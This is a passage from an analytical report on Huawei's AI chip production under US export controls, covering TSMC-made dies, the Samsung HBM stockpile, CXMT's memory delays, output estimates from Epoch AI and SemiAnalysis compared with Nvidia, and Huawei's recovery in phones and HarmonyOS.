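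TechInsights then examined the 910C and had completed its first analyses by August 2025 (TechInsights (2025)). It again found TSMC dies, along with memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC said this was the same die that TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a more recent one. This supports the idea that Huawei was using up a stockpile.

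It is less clear whether Huawei has stopped using TSMC altogether. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues mentioned a rumour that TSMC wafers were still reaching Huawei through another company, but they could not confirm it. In September, SemiAnalysis said it believed TSMC was making Huawei's 5 nm data-centre processors and its network switches on orders from shell companies. Neither claim has the kind of physical evidence TechInsights found for the Ascend dies.

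### The fine and the new rules

There is no sign that the United States has fined TSMC $1 billion, though several publications have reported that it did. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* explains that the figure reflects the legal maximum, twice the value of the illegal sales. Reuters reported in April 2025 that a fine of that size was possible. But when Applied Materials settled for $252 million in February 2026, the largest penalty the Bureau of Industry and Security had ever imposed was the $300 million that the American disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 for supplying Huawei. In August 2026 the House committee's chairman was still describing TSMC's penalty as potential.

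The US government responded mainly with a January 2025 rule on how chip factories vet their customers. A factory must presume that any chip it makes at 16 nm or below is a restricted AI chip and needs a licence, unless an exception applies. This moved the burden of proof from the government to the factory and its customer. One exception covers a list of approved designers that includes Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek but no company from mainland China.

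TSMC could still accept some Chinese orders after checking a design's computing power itself, until a rule ended this practice on 19 November 2026. Some Chinese AI chip designers had been using its 7 nm process this way, a source told Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). TSMC has since told affected customers that they need an American licence for anything at 16 nm or below. Without one, they can generally use only its 28 nm and 40 nm processes, for chips without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC is also checking customers' owners and shipping routes more closely, including for orders placed through subsidiaries abroad.

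### How much of Huawei's output came from TSMC

SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Since a 910C has two dies, the 2025 chips contained about 1.46 million dies. The 2024 chips contained between 507,000 and 760,000, depending on how many were 910Cs. The total for both years is 2.0 to 2.2 million dies, but Huawei would have needed 2.4 to 2.8 million if a quarter of 910Cs failed in packaging. TSMC's 2.9 million dies would have been enough for every Ascend that Huawei shipped, and the lower estimate of 2 million would have covered at least 70% of them.

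Huawei probably mixed its supplies of TSMC and SMIC dies, in which case the true share was smaller. SemiAnalysis expected in September 2025 that the TSMC stock would last up to another nine months, and SMIC was making dies throughout.

The production plans in a Financial Times report of February 2025 give a rough lower limit on TSMC's share of the dies. According to TrendForce, the report gave 200,000 910Bs for 2024 and a plan for 300,000 910Bs and 100,000 910Cs in 2025. If these figures covered only chips with SMIC dies, SMIC supplied about two fifths of the dies in 2024 and a third in 2025, and TSMC supplied the rest. TSMC's share over the two years was therefore probably between 60% and nearly 100%. Patel and colleagues favour the upper end. They wrote that every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained contained TSMC dies, though they didn't say how many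 chips that was.

This weakens much of the earlier commentary. CSET treated the 910B as proof that Huawei could design a strong AI chip and have it made in China, and called it "a true Chinese-made alternative" to Nvidia's A100. Huawei did design the chip, and SMIC could make some of the dies. But the large chip numbers of 2024 and 2025 were mostly leakage, as defined earlier, so they aren't evidence that the sanctions sped up Chinese manufacturing.

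The confusion may also have affected American policy. When the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025, officials had reportedly been impressed by CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system that links 384 Ascend 910C chips. The House Select Committee on China (2025) objected that the system beat Nvidia's equivalent only by using more than five times as many chips, and that the chips' key parts came from Taiwan and South Korea. The committee wanted the sales stopped, so it had reason to play down Huawei's abilities, but the teardown supports its claim about where the dies and memory came from.

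The committee went too far when it doubted that China could make such chips at scale "or even at all". Huawei has been mass-producing the Ascend 950PR, a version of the 950 with cheaper memory, since early 2026, and SMIC makes the dies.

The TSMC dies probably helped Huawei's phones too. According to SemiAnalysis, SMIC was giving Ascend only a small part of its advanced capacity in 2025, because phone chips yield better and made more commercial sense. Each wafer from Taiwan left SMIC more capacity for Kirin processors, so some of Huawei's recovery in phones may have depended on TSMC.

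## Memory supply and how many AI chips Huawei can make

By late 2025 Huawei was short of memory for its AI chips, not logic dies. SemiAnalysis calculated in September 2025 that SMIC needed to give Ascend at most 20,000 wafers a month, a third of the advanced capacity SemiAnalysis expected it to have in 2026. Even at early 2025's low yield of 16 good dies per wafer, that makes 3.8 million dies a year, enough for 1.9 million 910Cs before packaging losses. Huawei had far too little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for that many chips.

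### The December 2024 controls

Memory makers build HBM by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and linking the layers with tiny vertical connections. The leading makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Until the end of 2024, Chinese companies could buy HBM from them.

On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), with full compliance required by 31 December. The press had been reporting for months that controls were coming. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline, according to SemiAnalysis. It had stock to sell because it had failed to win orders from the main Western designers of AI chips, and its Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei. Samsung's direct sales came to 11.4 million stacks, and other suppliers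 brought the total to about 13 million.

SemiAnalysis says the controls covered anything more advanced than a memory generation called HBM2E. But Epoch AI identifies the Samsung stock as mostly HBM2E, and buyers had little reason to rush to buy it if the rule didn't cover it. Either the rule covered at least some HBM2E or buyers feared that it would.

In later trade talks, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax the HBM controls. SemiAnalysis finds it significant that they did not ask for access to TSMC or for lithography machines. This is decent evidence that Beijing, too, saw memory as the bottleneck, though negotiators also choose requests they think the other side might grant.

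### How long the stockpile lasts

A 910C uses eight stacks of 16 GB each, so 13 million stacks would be enough for 1.6 million chips if packaging never failed. Epoch AI estimated how much of this was left at the start of 2026:

1. The 13 million stacks held 208 million GB. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of it, or 166 million GB.
2. In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. These chips contain 97 million GB.
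3. If a fifth of the chips failed in packaging, Huawei used 122 million GB to make them.
4. That leaves about 45 million GB, enough for 350,000 more 910Cs, of which 280,000 would survive packaging.

Epoch AI also thinks smuggled memory went into some of the 2025 chips, which saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips. It therefore expects Huawei to make 430,000 910Cs in 2026 and use up the stockpile by the end of the year.

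The smuggling figure is the weakest part of the estimate. SemiAnalysis alleged that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, had supplied China with non-working chips that contained working HBM. Epoch AI assumed that unusual jumps in their monthly revenue came from smuggling, and divided that revenue by $15 per GB to estimate the amount of memory. It calls the result highly speculative. SemiAnalysis believes this route closed after it published its findings, but there may be others. Chinese buyers pay several times the normal price for HBM on the grey market, according to a report cited by TrendForce, so smugglers have a strong incentive to find other routes.

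The stockpile delayed the controls' effect on Huawei by about two years. Ascend output grew in 2025, the first full year of the controls.

### CXMT's slow start

China's main hope of replacing foreign HBM is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), founded in 2016 and now the country's largest DRAM maker. It caught up quickly in ordinary DRAM, partly by hiring engineers from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. American toolmakers also taught it parts of the process, according to SemiAnalysis. CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to put it on the Entity List, but it was still not listed in September 2025.

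HBM has taken longer. By autumn 2025, CXMT had reportedly sent Huawei samples of HBM3, the generation after HBM2E, and planned to mass-produce it in 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*. In January 2026, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* reported delays, which it blamed on technical barriers and official requirements to use Chinese suppliers. Those requirements help Chinese toolmakers but hurt the AI chip designers who are waiting for memory. Later reports from South Korea, relayed in Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, said CXMT's HBM3 was still in testing and unlikely to be ready within the year.

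CXMT is now moving to the next generation, HBM3E. Reuters reported on 28 October 2026 that it would start production within two months, even though only 20–30% of its chips worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). Companies do not normally start production at such a low yield. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, links the decision to China's memory shortage and to restrictions on importing the equipment it needs.

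One bad layer can ruin the whole stack, as with Huawei's folded phone chips. If each layer of an eight-layer stack has a 96% chance of being good and correctly bonded, 72% of the stacks work, compared with only 25% if the chance is 84%. CXMT may therefore be fairly close to SK Hynix on each step and still get about a third as much usable memory from a wafer.

The other supplier is XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker. Epoch AI assumes XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

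### The Ascend 950PR

Huawei responded to the shortage by splitting its 2026 AI chip into two versions with the same logic dies. The 950DT has 144 GB of fast memory that delivers 4 terabytes per second (TB/s). The 950PR has 128 GB but delivers only 1.6 TB/s, half as much as the older 910C.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* reported that Huawei calls the memory in both versions its own HBM. Huawei has not disclosed who makes it. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. The memory's low bandwidth fits this, as does a purported photograph of the chip that shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

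The loss of bandwidth slows a chatbot more when it writes an answer than when it reads the prompt. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill, which needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte read from memory. It then writes the answer one word fragment at a time, a stage called decode, and has to read much of the model again for each fragment. If each step requires reading 40 GB, a 950PR can manage 40 steps a second and a 950DT can manage 100. The two chips do arithmetic at the same speed, but the 950PR would spend most of its time in decode waiting for data.

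Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill, where slower memory reduces performance the least, and can use its scarce HBM in the 950DT, which suits decode. In 2025 SemiAnalysis dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models and for running them at scale. Huawei has found a use for it in about half of its 2026 chips, but these are specialised and need other chips to work alongside them.

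The shortage still affects the 950DT. Huawei recently raised the chip's price by 60%, telling customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of them in one data centre, half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### Estimates of Huawei's output

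Published estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four, partly because they count different things. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department gave the lowest, 200,000 AI chips for all of China. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, cites this figure and makes its own estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025). In September 2025 Bloomberg reported Huawei's production plans, citing unnamed people familiar with them (Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*).

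| Source | Date | Output in 2025 | Output in 2026 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 chips, all of China | None given | Official statement |
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | 805,000 chips | 250,000–300,000 chips from CXMT's memory alone | Model of die and memory supply |
| Bloomberg | September 2025 | Up to 1 million dies | Up to 1.6 million dies | People familiar with Huawei's plans |
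| Council on Foreign Relations | December 2025 | 400,000 chips (high case 800,000) | 1 million chips (high case 2 million) | Top of the public estimates, then doubled |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 chips | 1.5 million chips | Model of each source of memory |

Bloomberg's figure of 1.6 million for 2026 refers to dies, not chips. Its sources expected 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a new chip with four, for a total of 700,000 chips. The die figure also includes dies that Huawei already had in stock, so it overstates what SMIC would make in the year.

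The Commerce Department's figure looks much too low. SemiAnalysis said at the time that estimates of 200,000 were far too low, and later counts for 2025 are about four times higher. The figure would be easier to defend if the officials meant only chips that China could make without foreign dies and memory, but they were also answering critics who said the controls had failed.

SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 has held up better than Huawei's total output suggests. It predicted that China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025 if no more HBM was smuggled in. Huawei is on course to make nearly twice as many, but half of them are 950PRs. Epoch AI estimates that domestic HBM will be enough for only 240,000 chips, just below the range SemiAnalysis gave a year earlier.

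To gauge the effect of the HBM controls, SemiAnalysis also estimated that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited memory. This is probably too high. At 16 good dies per wafer, 5 million 910Cs would take 52,000 wafers a month before packaging losses, nearly all of SMIC's advanced capacity, leaving almost nothing for phones. But a third of that capacity would still have been enough for well over a million 910Cs a year, far more than Huawei can make with domestic HBM.

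### Converting chips into computing power

Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of an H100. In the 8-bit arithmetic common in AI, an H100 does 1,979 trillion operations a second and an Ascend 950 does about 1,000 trillion, so a 950 counts as 0.51 of an H100. The 910C has no built-in support for 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's total implies that each 910C counts as about 0.79 of an H100.

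| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese memory, probably not HBM | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Samsung stockpile and smuggling | 430,000 | 339,000 |
| 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggling | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | about 880,000 |

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips average 3.9 H100-equivalents each, or 23 million in total. Huawei's output of 0.88 million H100-equivalents is 3.8% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the figure reaches 6%.

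Huawei's real share may be lower. The 240,000 950DTs need HBM3 or better, and Epoch AI made its estimate before the October report that CXMT was only about to start producing HBM3E. CXMT may have been making HBM3 for Huawei without announcing it, but if it was not, and none of these 950DTs shipped in 2026, Huawei's share would fall to 3.3%. Huawei's less mature software would also leave more of each chip's peak speed unused.

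The Council on Foreign Relations had reached a similar result by a cruder method. Under its high assumptions, Huawei produced 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and would produce 4% as much in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Under its main assumptions, the share was below 3% and would fall to 1%. The Council took Huawei's weakness as evidence that the controls were working, and used it to argue against the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China. It calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's later numbers support this. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so three million would have more than three times the computing power of Huawei's entire output for 2026.

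SMIC is now making the 950PR's dies in volume, which undercuts one part of the Council's case. The Council noted that Huawei's chips for 2026 would be weaker than the 910C and took this as a possible sign that Huawei was struggling to make AI chips in China. But in return for the lower performance, Huawei got a chip that China could make itself.

### Forecasts for 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI's forecasts exclude stockpiled and smuggled HBM, to show how many chips Huawei could keep making with only Chinese-made HBM. They also exclude chips like the 950PR. On this basis, Huawei's 2026 output is only the 240,000 950DTs, which have about 0.5% of the computing power of Nvidia's output, instead of 3.8%. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to grow to almost 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia.

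Epoch AI starts from SemiAnalysis's estimates of CXMT's HBM capacity, which rises from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. It treats these as year-end rates and allows five months for a wafer to become a finished chip. These two adjustments cut estimated 2026 output by three quarters. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% to 65% by 2028, as rivals such as Cambricon and Alibaba compete for it.

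The table shows how many times larger Nvidia's figure is than Huawei's.

| Nvidia's lead in | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Arithmetic speed per GB of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Bandwidth per GB of HBM | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

Nvidia's lead in total computing power is the product of the two rows above it. Its advantage in memory supply shrinks quickly as CXMT expands, but its chips do more and more arithmetic with each gigabyte. By 2028, extra HBM would therefore help Huawei less than it does now.

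This forecast depends heavily on how much memory Nvidia puts in its Rubin Ultra chip. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB, but reports have ranged from 192 GB to 1 TB. At 1 TB, Nvidia would use four times as much memory for the same arithmetic as Epoch AI assumes, and its total lead over Huawei in 2028 would fall to roughly 25 times if nothing else changed. Huawei could also make more chips by putting less memory in each, but it would need more logic dies from SMIC.

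Huawei would have to smuggle an implausible amount of HBM to narrow the gap with Nvidia much. If it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, it would pay more than $40 billion and still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

Epoch AI's rough calculation for 2030 assumes that China will have capacity for 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year, well above a published estimate of 1.4 million, and that 30% of them will go to HBM. Chinese HBM capacity would then be 18 times its level at the end of 2026, and Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents, or 12–18% of Nvidia's expected 2028 output. Nvidia will presumably be making much more by 2030, so Huawei's output would be a smaller share of Nvidia's that year. The calculation also relies on guesses about the Ascend 980, for which Huawei has not published specifications.

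### Comparing memory bandwidth

Huawei trails Nvidia by less in memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei's total memory bandwidth would be 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, about three times the corresponding percentages for computing power. Memory bandwidth has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed across the industry, so being three or four years behind is less of a disadvantage for Huawei in bandwidth.

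Huawei's share is even larger if every 2026 chip is included. The 240,000 950DTs behind the 1.4% figure have a combined bandwidth of about 1 million TB/s. All 1.5 million chips together have 3.9 million TB/s, which would be 5% to 6% of Nvidia's total. This may be the more useful number for companies that mainly want to run models, but it is still a small fraction.

### Linking weak chips into large systems

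Huawei's main reply to all this is that customers buy systems, not single chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 fills 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips in one rack. For late 2026, Huawei also planned the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 Ascend 950s. According to The Straits Times, Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan wrote that advances like these in packaging and networking were narrowing the effective gap with Nvidia.

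Huawei said in September 2026 that it had shipped more than 1,000 systems to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), though it did not say how many chips were in each. If each had 384, the systems would contain more than 384,000 chips, a large part of the 910Cs that Huawei has made.

Linking chips doesn't increase their combined peak speed, however. An Ascend 950 does 2,000 trillion operations a second in 4-bit arithmetic and Nvidia's B300 does 13,500 trillion, so a SuperPoD with 8,192 chips has the peak speed of about 1,200 B300s, or 17 Nvidia racks. The same number of Nvidia chips would fill 114 racks. A SuperPoD gives one customer a powerful machine, but it uses chips that Huawei could have sold to others.

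The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that, even under its high assumptions, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, against almost 300,000 Nvidia racks. This comparison understates Huawei's output because it counts each SuperPoD as one system, when each is equivalent to 17 Nvidia racks. The 600 SuperPoDs would therefore equal about 10,000 Nvidia racks, and adding the CloudMatrix systems would bring Huawei to only around 5% of Nvidia's total.

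The network is the other weak point. In an Nvidia rack, all 72 chips can send data to one another at 900 GB/s at the same time. The chips in CloudMatrix 384 can do the same at 400 GB/s. Huawei can't extend this design to 8,192 chips, so the SuperPoD has layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and 8 groups in the whole system. Its advertised speed of 1 TB/s per chip is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network. Data going to a chip in another group passes through shared links, which can become congested. Huawei has not published figures that would show how much this slows the system, such as the data rate between one half and the other.

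How much slow links between chips matter depends on the work. Many language models have a large number of specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each word fragment. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips leaves each chip with less to store and run. The chips exchange many messages, but Huawei says 96% of them are only two bytes long, so slow links do little harm. They would do more harm to work that moves more data over long distances. Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek still train their models mostly on Nvidia chips.

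Large systems also use more power. Nvidia can connect the chips in a rack with copper cables, but links between racks need optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light and back. These modules draw power and fail more often than copper cables. In September 2026 Huawei announced a system of 4,096 Ascend 960 chips in which 5,500 new optical units replace 40,000 ordinary modules. Huawei said this saves more than 550 kilowatts, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). That is about 134 watts per chip, from changing only part of the network. Power is probably more of a cost than a limit for Huawei's customers in China, since the Council on Foreign Relations lists electricity generation as an area where China equals or surpasses the United States.

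Huawei has moved up the launch of the Ascend 960 from the end of 2027. It now plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of that year and the 960PR in the third. The 4,096-chip system delivers 8 billion billion 8-bit operations a second, or about 1,950 trillion per chip, which is twice the speed of the 950 and almost the same as that of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The system matches the peak speed of a SuperPoD with 8,192 Ascend 950 chips, so only half as many chips need to communicate.

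Memory for the Ascend 960DT will be harder to supply. Each chip has 288 GB at 9.6 TB/s, according to the Russian news site ServerNews (*ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти*, 2026). Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs of 2026 are a cheaper version with only 96 GB each. A 960DT would therefore use three times as much HBM for twice the computing power, and a 4,096-chip system would use as much HBM as about 12,000 of those 950DTs.

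## Huawei's recovery in the Chinese market

Huawei produces less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia, but its business in China has recovered well. It leads the Chinese phone market with its own chips and operating system, sells more AI chips there than Nvidia, and spends almost twice as much on research as it did before the sanctions. This recovery is the best evidence that the sanctions backfired at the level of a single company.

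### Before and after

The table compares Huawei's latest figures with earlier ones. The last full year before the listing was 2018, and the 2019 phone shares include Honor, which Huawei sold in 2020.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 721 billion yuan (2018), 891 billion (2020) | 881 billion yuan (2025) |
| Research spending | 102 billion yuan (2018) | 192 billion yuan (2025) |
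| Revenue from outside China | 41% of total (2019) | About 30% (2025) |
| Share of China's phone market | 37% (2019) | 21% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Share of world phone shipments | 20% (2019) | 4% (December 2024) |
| Phones, tablets and computers on HarmonyOS | None (2018) | 103 million (December 2026) |
| AI chip revenue | Almost none (2018) | $7.5 billion (2025), about $12 billion expected (2026) |

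Huawei (2026) reported a net profit of 68 billion yuan for 2025. Its revenue was 22% higher than in 2018 and about 1% below the 2020 record, so it took five years to return to roughly its 2020 level. If sales had stayed there, Huawei would have taken in about 730 billion yuan ($100 billion) more over those five years, though part of that shortfall comes from the sale of Honor. Revenue growth slowed from 22.4% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025, according to Reuters' *Huawei 2025 Revenue Growth Barely a Tenth of 2024* (2026).

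Huawei spent 21.8% of its revenue on research in 2025, up from 14% in 2018, and more than half of its employees now work in research. Balbontin argues that the restrictions forced this increase. But Huawei's research budget had already more than tripled between 2013 and 2020, after inflation, and it grew more slowly afterwards. The percentage also rose partly because revenue fell. Huawei spent about 16% of its revenue on research in 2020, and the same budget would have been 22% of 2021's much lower revenue.

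The most recent increase in research spending was larger, at 25.2% in the first half of 2026. It brought spending to 121 billion yuan, while net profit fell 36%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei H1 profit drop quickens to 36 per cent on rising costs* (2026). Profit had fallen 32% in the same months of 2025. Rising memory prices explain some of the decline, and they hurt other phone makers too. But Huawei also has to pay to develop its own chips, operating system and AI software, while many of its Chinese rivals can get theirs from Qualcomm, Google or Nvidia.

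### Phones and HarmonyOS

Huawei regained first place in China's phone market for the whole of 2025, according to *Huawei nears record revenue amid ongoing US export controls* (Lim, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, it shipped 12.2 million phones there and was the only major brand with double-digit growth, while the market shrank by 15.4%. TechNode's *Huawei grows as China’s smartphone shipments fall 15.4% in third quarter* (2026) reports these figures from the research firm IDC, which attributes Huawei's growth to its wide range of models and modest price increases.

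Huawei's 21% share is below the 37% it held in 2019, but much of the gap exists because the 2019 figure included Honor. Balbontin calculates that Huawei and Honor together averaged 29% of the Chinese market between 2022 and 2024. By that measure, the two brands had recovered most of their 2019 share.

Phones are better evidence of recovery than AI chips because Huawei has to compete for phone buyers. Apple had 17.8% of the Chinese market in the same quarter, and buyers could also choose Xiaomi, OPPO or vivo. Those brands' shipments fell by 17% to 25%.

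HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system, has also grown quickly. Version 5, released in October 2024, was the first without Android code or the Linux kernel that Android runs on. At the end of 2025, 36 million devices ran version 5 or its successor, according to TechNode (2026). *Huawei's homegrown HarmonyOS tops 100 million devices* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that the number passed 100 million in November 2026. Huawei ships about 12 million phones a quarter in China, so some of the increase probably came from people installing the new software on phones they already owned.

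Some published figures are much larger, such as Balbontin's nearly a billion HarmonyOS users. Yicai Global's *Over 1.48 Billion IoT Devices Are Running on Huawei’s HarmonyOS* (2026) shows where such figures come from, since only 103 million of those devices are phones, tablets or computers. The rest are other connected devices, which can include printers and household appliances. These matter to Huawei but don't compete with Android phones.

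HarmonyOS is probably the clearest case of the sanctions speeding up Chinese development. Huawei had been working on parts of it since about 2014 as a backup plan, and released the first version in August 2019, three months after the US added the company to the Entity List. With full access to Android, Huawei would have had little reason to make its customers switch. It also had the engineers and users that an operating system needs, and, unlike advanced chipmaking, the work required no foreign machines.

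The damage to American companies from HarmonyOS is easy to overstate. Google had little to lose from Huawei's phones in China, which already blocked its app store and services. Microsoft did lose a customer when its licence for Huawei's laptops expired.

### How lost suppliers became Chinese demand

Before 2019, a Chinese company that made a slightly worse component than its American rival had little chance of selling to Huawei, because testing a new supplier takes months and a bad part can ruin a product. Once Huawei lost the American part, it had to find a replacement and help the supplier improve it. Huawei says that by 2023 it had replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned over 4,000 circuit boards, which is consistent with the growth of Chinese toolmakers described earlier.

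Huawei moved some of its orders from American companies to other foreign ones. It replaced testing machines from Teradyne, an American company, with machines from its Japanese competitor Advantest, whose products the American rules did not cover. Advantest's share of the world market for chip testers rose from 43% in 2020 to 58% in 2024, and Teradyne's fell by about as much. Balbontin attributes this shift to the controls, but one customer can hardly explain a change that large, and the boom in AI chips probably helped Advantest more.

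State money made the switch less risky. The central and Shenzhen governments gave Huawei more than 215 billion yuan ($30 billion) to buy two chip plants and build at least three more, according to Balbontin, whose sources include a warning from an American trade group. Huawei's investment company, Hubble, has put money into at least 100 start-ups, including makers of lithography equipment and of materials for the light-sensitive coating. A start-up that has Huawei as both a shareholder and a customer has the money to expand before its product is as good as the foreign one.

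But little of this support was new. Huawei had received an estimated $75 billion in state support by 2019, mostly as credit and tax breaks, and it set up Hubble shortly before the listing. The sanctions probably increased the money and changed what it was for, but they did not create the policy of backing Huawei.

Huawei's AI chip customers came mainly from Nvidia. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says the company had about 95% of China's market before the export controls. Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had around 40% in 2025 and predicted that Nvidia's share would fall to about 8% and Huawei's would rise to 50% in 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026).

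US restrictions started this shift, and China continued it by keeping out Nvidia's H20 and later the stronger H200 after Washington allowed their sale, as *China's AI ascent leaves Trump a stark choice* (Cao and Ji, 2026) describes. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese officials want domestic companies to meet up to 80% of demand. Huawei has a 50% share partly because Nvidia, its strongest competitor, could not sell freely in China, so the figure is weak evidence of how many customers would choose Ascend over Nvidia.

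Huawei nevertheless expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The forecast is based on orders Huawei had received by the spring. AI chips made up about 6% of its total revenue in 2025.

The two numbers also give a rough check on the output estimates. Dividing $7.5 billion by SemiAnalysis's 805,000 chips gives about $9,300 a chip, and dividing $12 billion by Epoch AI's 1.5 million gives $8,000. Both are far below the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT. The 950PR uses cheaper memory and presumably costs less, and Huawei may use many chips in its own cloud business. Huawei also raised the 950DT's price after the $12 billion projection. If none of this explains the gap, Huawei is making fewer chips than estimated.

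### CANN and DeepSeek

Developers usually write AI models in PyTorch, a free programming framework. PyTorch does the arithmetic through software written for each chip, which is CUDA on Nvidia chips and CANN on Huawei's Ascend chips. If CANN has a fast routine for every operation in a model, moving the model to Ascend is fairly easy. If a routine is slow or missing, the developer has to write one or wait for Huawei to do it.

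Large customers find gaps in Huawei's Ascend products, and each repair helps the next customer. US limits on Nvidia's sales to China pushed Chinese AI companies towards Ascend, which gave Huawei demanding users that it could not easily have gained by spending money.

In September 2026 DeepSeek released software tools that make Ascend chips easier for other developers to use, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). HiSilicon says software, not the chips, was the main obstacle, and that this has changed over the past 18 months. But it also says new kinds of AI model have made developers less dependent on CUDA's special features. That would have helped Huawei even if Nvidia had been free to sell in China.

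DeepSeek is the best test of how good the software has become, but training a model is very different from running it. In training, thousands of chips process text in parallel for weeks, exchanging results after every step so that they all continue with the same version of the model. One failed chip or slow connection can delay the rest. Once the model is trained, small groups of chips can answer separate requests, so if one group fails, a few users lose their answers and the other groups keep working.

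In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips and failed, even with Huawei engineers in its office. The newspaper's sources blamed unstable chips, slow connections between chips and weaker software than Nvidia's. DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia chips and used Ascend chips to run it.

In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, which it had adapted to run on Ascend. Six days earlier, Huang had called such a move "a horrible outcome" for the United States, according to Cao and Ji. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent then placed large orders for the 950PR, according to The Deep Dive's *Huawei Eyes $12 Billion in AI Chip Revenue*. DeepSeek's work may have helped sell Ascend to other companies, though the shortage of Nvidia chips would have produced orders too.

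DeepSeek failed to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025. Its success in 2026 was in running models, which it was already doing on Ascend in 2025, so the two results don't show rapid progress. Analysts told the Associated Press that training models like DeepSeek's still relies on Nvidia chips.

Ascend chips can train language models, as Huawei has done with its own Pangu models. But Huawei's engineers wrote CANN and can fix its faults as they find them, which outside customers can't do. The case that customers had made CANN competitive would be much stronger if DeepSeek or another independent company trained a leading model on Ascend from start to finish.

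### The $33 billion estimate

Balbontin argues in an October 2025 report that the sanctions made Huawei more innovative and hurt the American companies that used to supply it. Balbontin estimates that these companies lost at least $33 billion in sales from 2021 to 2024. The estimate is based on the share of Huawei's operating costs that went to American suppliers, which was about 33% before the restrictions. Anecdotal evidence suggested that the share was still 5–10% afterwards because some companies had licences, but Balbontin assumed 15% to keep the estimate conservative. The lost sales are the difference between the two shares, multiplied by Huawei's operating costs.

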